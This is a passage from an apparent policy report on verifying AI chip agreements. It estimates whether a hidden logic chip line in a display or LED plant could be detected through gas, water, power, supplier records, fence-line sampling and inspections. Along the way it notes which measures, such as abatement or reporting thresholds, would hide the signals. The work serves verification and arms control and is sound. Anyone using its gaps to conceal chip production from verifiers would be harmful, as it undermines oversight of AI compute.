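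Silane use would be a better sign of an added logic line at an LED plant than at the other host plants, while ammonia and hydrogen use would be little help there. The 50-reactor LED plant uses about 0.3 tonnes of silane a year. A 10,000-wafer line would roughly double that, but a 1,000-wafer line would add about a tenth, which a normal change in production could also explain.

### What each observer could measure

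The table below applies to a logic line inside an existing display plant. "Total" means the observer could measure the whole site's use or emissions but could not separate the logic line's share from the display plant's.

| Observer | Power and cooling | Water volume | Fluorinated gases | Tungsten, cobalt and azoles | Machines and purifiers | Effect of abatement or wastewater treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
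| Satellite analyst | New fans or transformers | No | No | No | New buildings only | None on heat |
| Distant air station | No | No | Regional total | No | No | Makes a weak signal weaker |
| Fence-line sampler | Visible plume | No | Yes, if untreated | Yes, at a separate outfall | No | Can remove most of the signal |
| Utility | Total | Total supplied and discharged | No | Only if it tests the sewer | No | Recycling changes water totals; none on electricity |
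| Gas supplier | No | No | Purchases of each gas | No | Some gas purifiers | None |
| Regulator with permit data | Boilers and generators | Permitted flows | Reported emissions or use | Only listed pollutants | Only listed equipment | Hides gas use where reports cover only releases |
| Inspector | Yes | Yes | Yes, before abatement | Yes, at the drain | Yes | Little, if sampling comes first |

Satellite images and distant monitoring stations would reveal little about a logic line of 10,000 wafer starts per month. An analyst might notice four to six new fans, but a display expansion would also need them. The line would release at most about 1.3 tonnes of NF3 a year, far less than the 200-tonne uncertainty in the station-based estimate for China.

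A fence-line sampler would detect a logic line more easily if the line had no abatement. Under the dispersion assumptions used for Hsinchu, 1,000 wafer starts per month would then add about 10 parts per trillion of C2F6 one kilometre downwind, twice the normal background. Default abatement would cut that to 0.2 parts per trillion, which is too little to measure reliably.

The sampler could also use the host's SF6 to correct for the weather. Wind and stack height dilute all the gases in a well-mixed plume about equally, so the ratio of CHF3 to SF6 should stay roughly constant while the individual readings rise and fall. With no abatement, a 10,000-wafer line would make that ratio about 13 times as high, and a 1,000-wafer line would roughly double it. Separate stacks or different abatement would make the comparison unreliable, and better SF6 abatement on the host would also raise the ratio.

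Utilities have the best measurements of a plant's total consumption, but any one utility's records may be incomplete. China Daily reports that one of BOE's plants in Beijing uses reclaimed water because the district had used up its water allowance. Drinking-water records there would therefore be a poor guide to production. The electricity supplier is more likely to have a complete total, unless the site generates its own power.

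Industrial gas companies are unusually close to their customers. Air Liquide planned to build, own and run nitrogen plants with a capacity of 75,000 cubic metres an hour for BOE's organic LED displays, and to supply oxygen, hydrogen, argon and carbon dioxide to BOE's fabs in two cities. BOE also lists an Air Liquide company among the Wuhan plant's emergency contacts and records a bulk gas station next door. If a logic line used 1 cubic metre of nitrogen an hour for each monthly wafer start, the smallest line would take a little over 1% of a supply of 75,000 cubic metres an hour, which the supplier would be unlikely to question. An order for C4F6 would be easier to notice, but a different company might deliver it.

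A regulator may have a detailed file on a plant and still not test for the right things. Wisconsin's nearest air monitor to the Foxconn site was about 10 miles away and measured ozone, according to Wright. The permit required fluoride tests for three years after each of the first two phases opened, so a line added later would have come after the required tests ended.

The IPCC's rules for national inventories leave another gap. A plant that adopts a gas with no default emission factor should measure emissions of it only if the gas makes up more than 1% of the plant's greenhouse gas use by mass. At a host using 600 tonnes of NF3 a year, each of the heavier etching gases for a 10,000-wafer line would fall below that threshold.

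Public files are even weaker. BOE published how many tonnes of each main hazardous chemical it stores, but withheld the chemicals' names and its process descriptions as trade secrets. An outsider can still learn from the plan's accident scenarios that the plant has silane, phosphine, chlorine and ammonia, which are normal for a display maker. The environmental bureau presumably has more detail, and an AI agreement could give verifiers a right to see it.

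If the host plant had to admit an inspector, the inspector would have little trouble finding a logic line. TSMC separates its waste water into 39 streams, including one for polishing waste with copper and another for polishing waste with cobalt, and recovers both metals as bars. BOE's plan describes six process waste streams, none of them for polishing waste. Extra water purifiers, 300-millimetre wafer carriers and lithography machines would be even clearer evidence, and the inspector could find them without analysing any chemicals.

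Scher and Thiergart rate inspections of chip fabs as highly feasible and think they could be ready in less than a year. The inspections they describe include cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. But a display plant would not be on a list of chip fabs, so the agreement would need a way to add it.

### Totals or records?

The results indicate that a logic line of 1,000 wafer starts per month would be too small to notice in a large display plant's totals, but it would need gases, metals and equipment that the plant has little reason to use. Verifiers could look for signs of these if an agreement gave them access to supplier records and waste samples. Without that access, a line that could make hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year might go unnoticed at a display plant, though probably not at a small LED plant.

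The case for records is stronger, but false alarms could make them hard to use. Suppose verifiers screened 200 host plants, one of which contained a logic line, with a test that caught 90% of hidden lines. If 5% of innocent plants also failed, there would be about 10 false alarms, and a plant that failed would have only an 8% chance of containing the line. If verifiers required a combination of signs that only 0.5% of innocent plants showed, they would get about one false alarm, and the chance would rise to nearly half. That would be enough to justify an inspection, but nobody has measured how often innocent display plants buy C4F6 or discharge cobalt.

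It is therefore better to look for combinations of chemicals than for a single suspicious one. C4F6 could be for research, tungsten could come from the city's water and arsine could be for a small sensor line. All three would be very hard to explain at a plant that claimed to make only LCD panels, especially if its power use had risen without a matching increase in glass use.

Records of machine sales could provide an earlier warning, because the machines have to arrive before the line can use any gas. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes monitoring fab suppliers for undeclared sales of materials and chipmaking machines, with video surveillance at the most centralised suppliers. Chemical records would be a useful backup where a country makes its own machines or already has some in storage.

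Annual emissions reports are especially slow to reveal a new line. A line in regular production would finish its first wafers within two or three months, but the report might not appear until well after the year had ended. By then, even the smallest line could have made several hundred thousand chips. TSMC's experience suggests that a new line would use water, and presumably power and gas, for months while engineers got it working. Monthly delivery records could reveal the line during that period, before it had made many useful processors.
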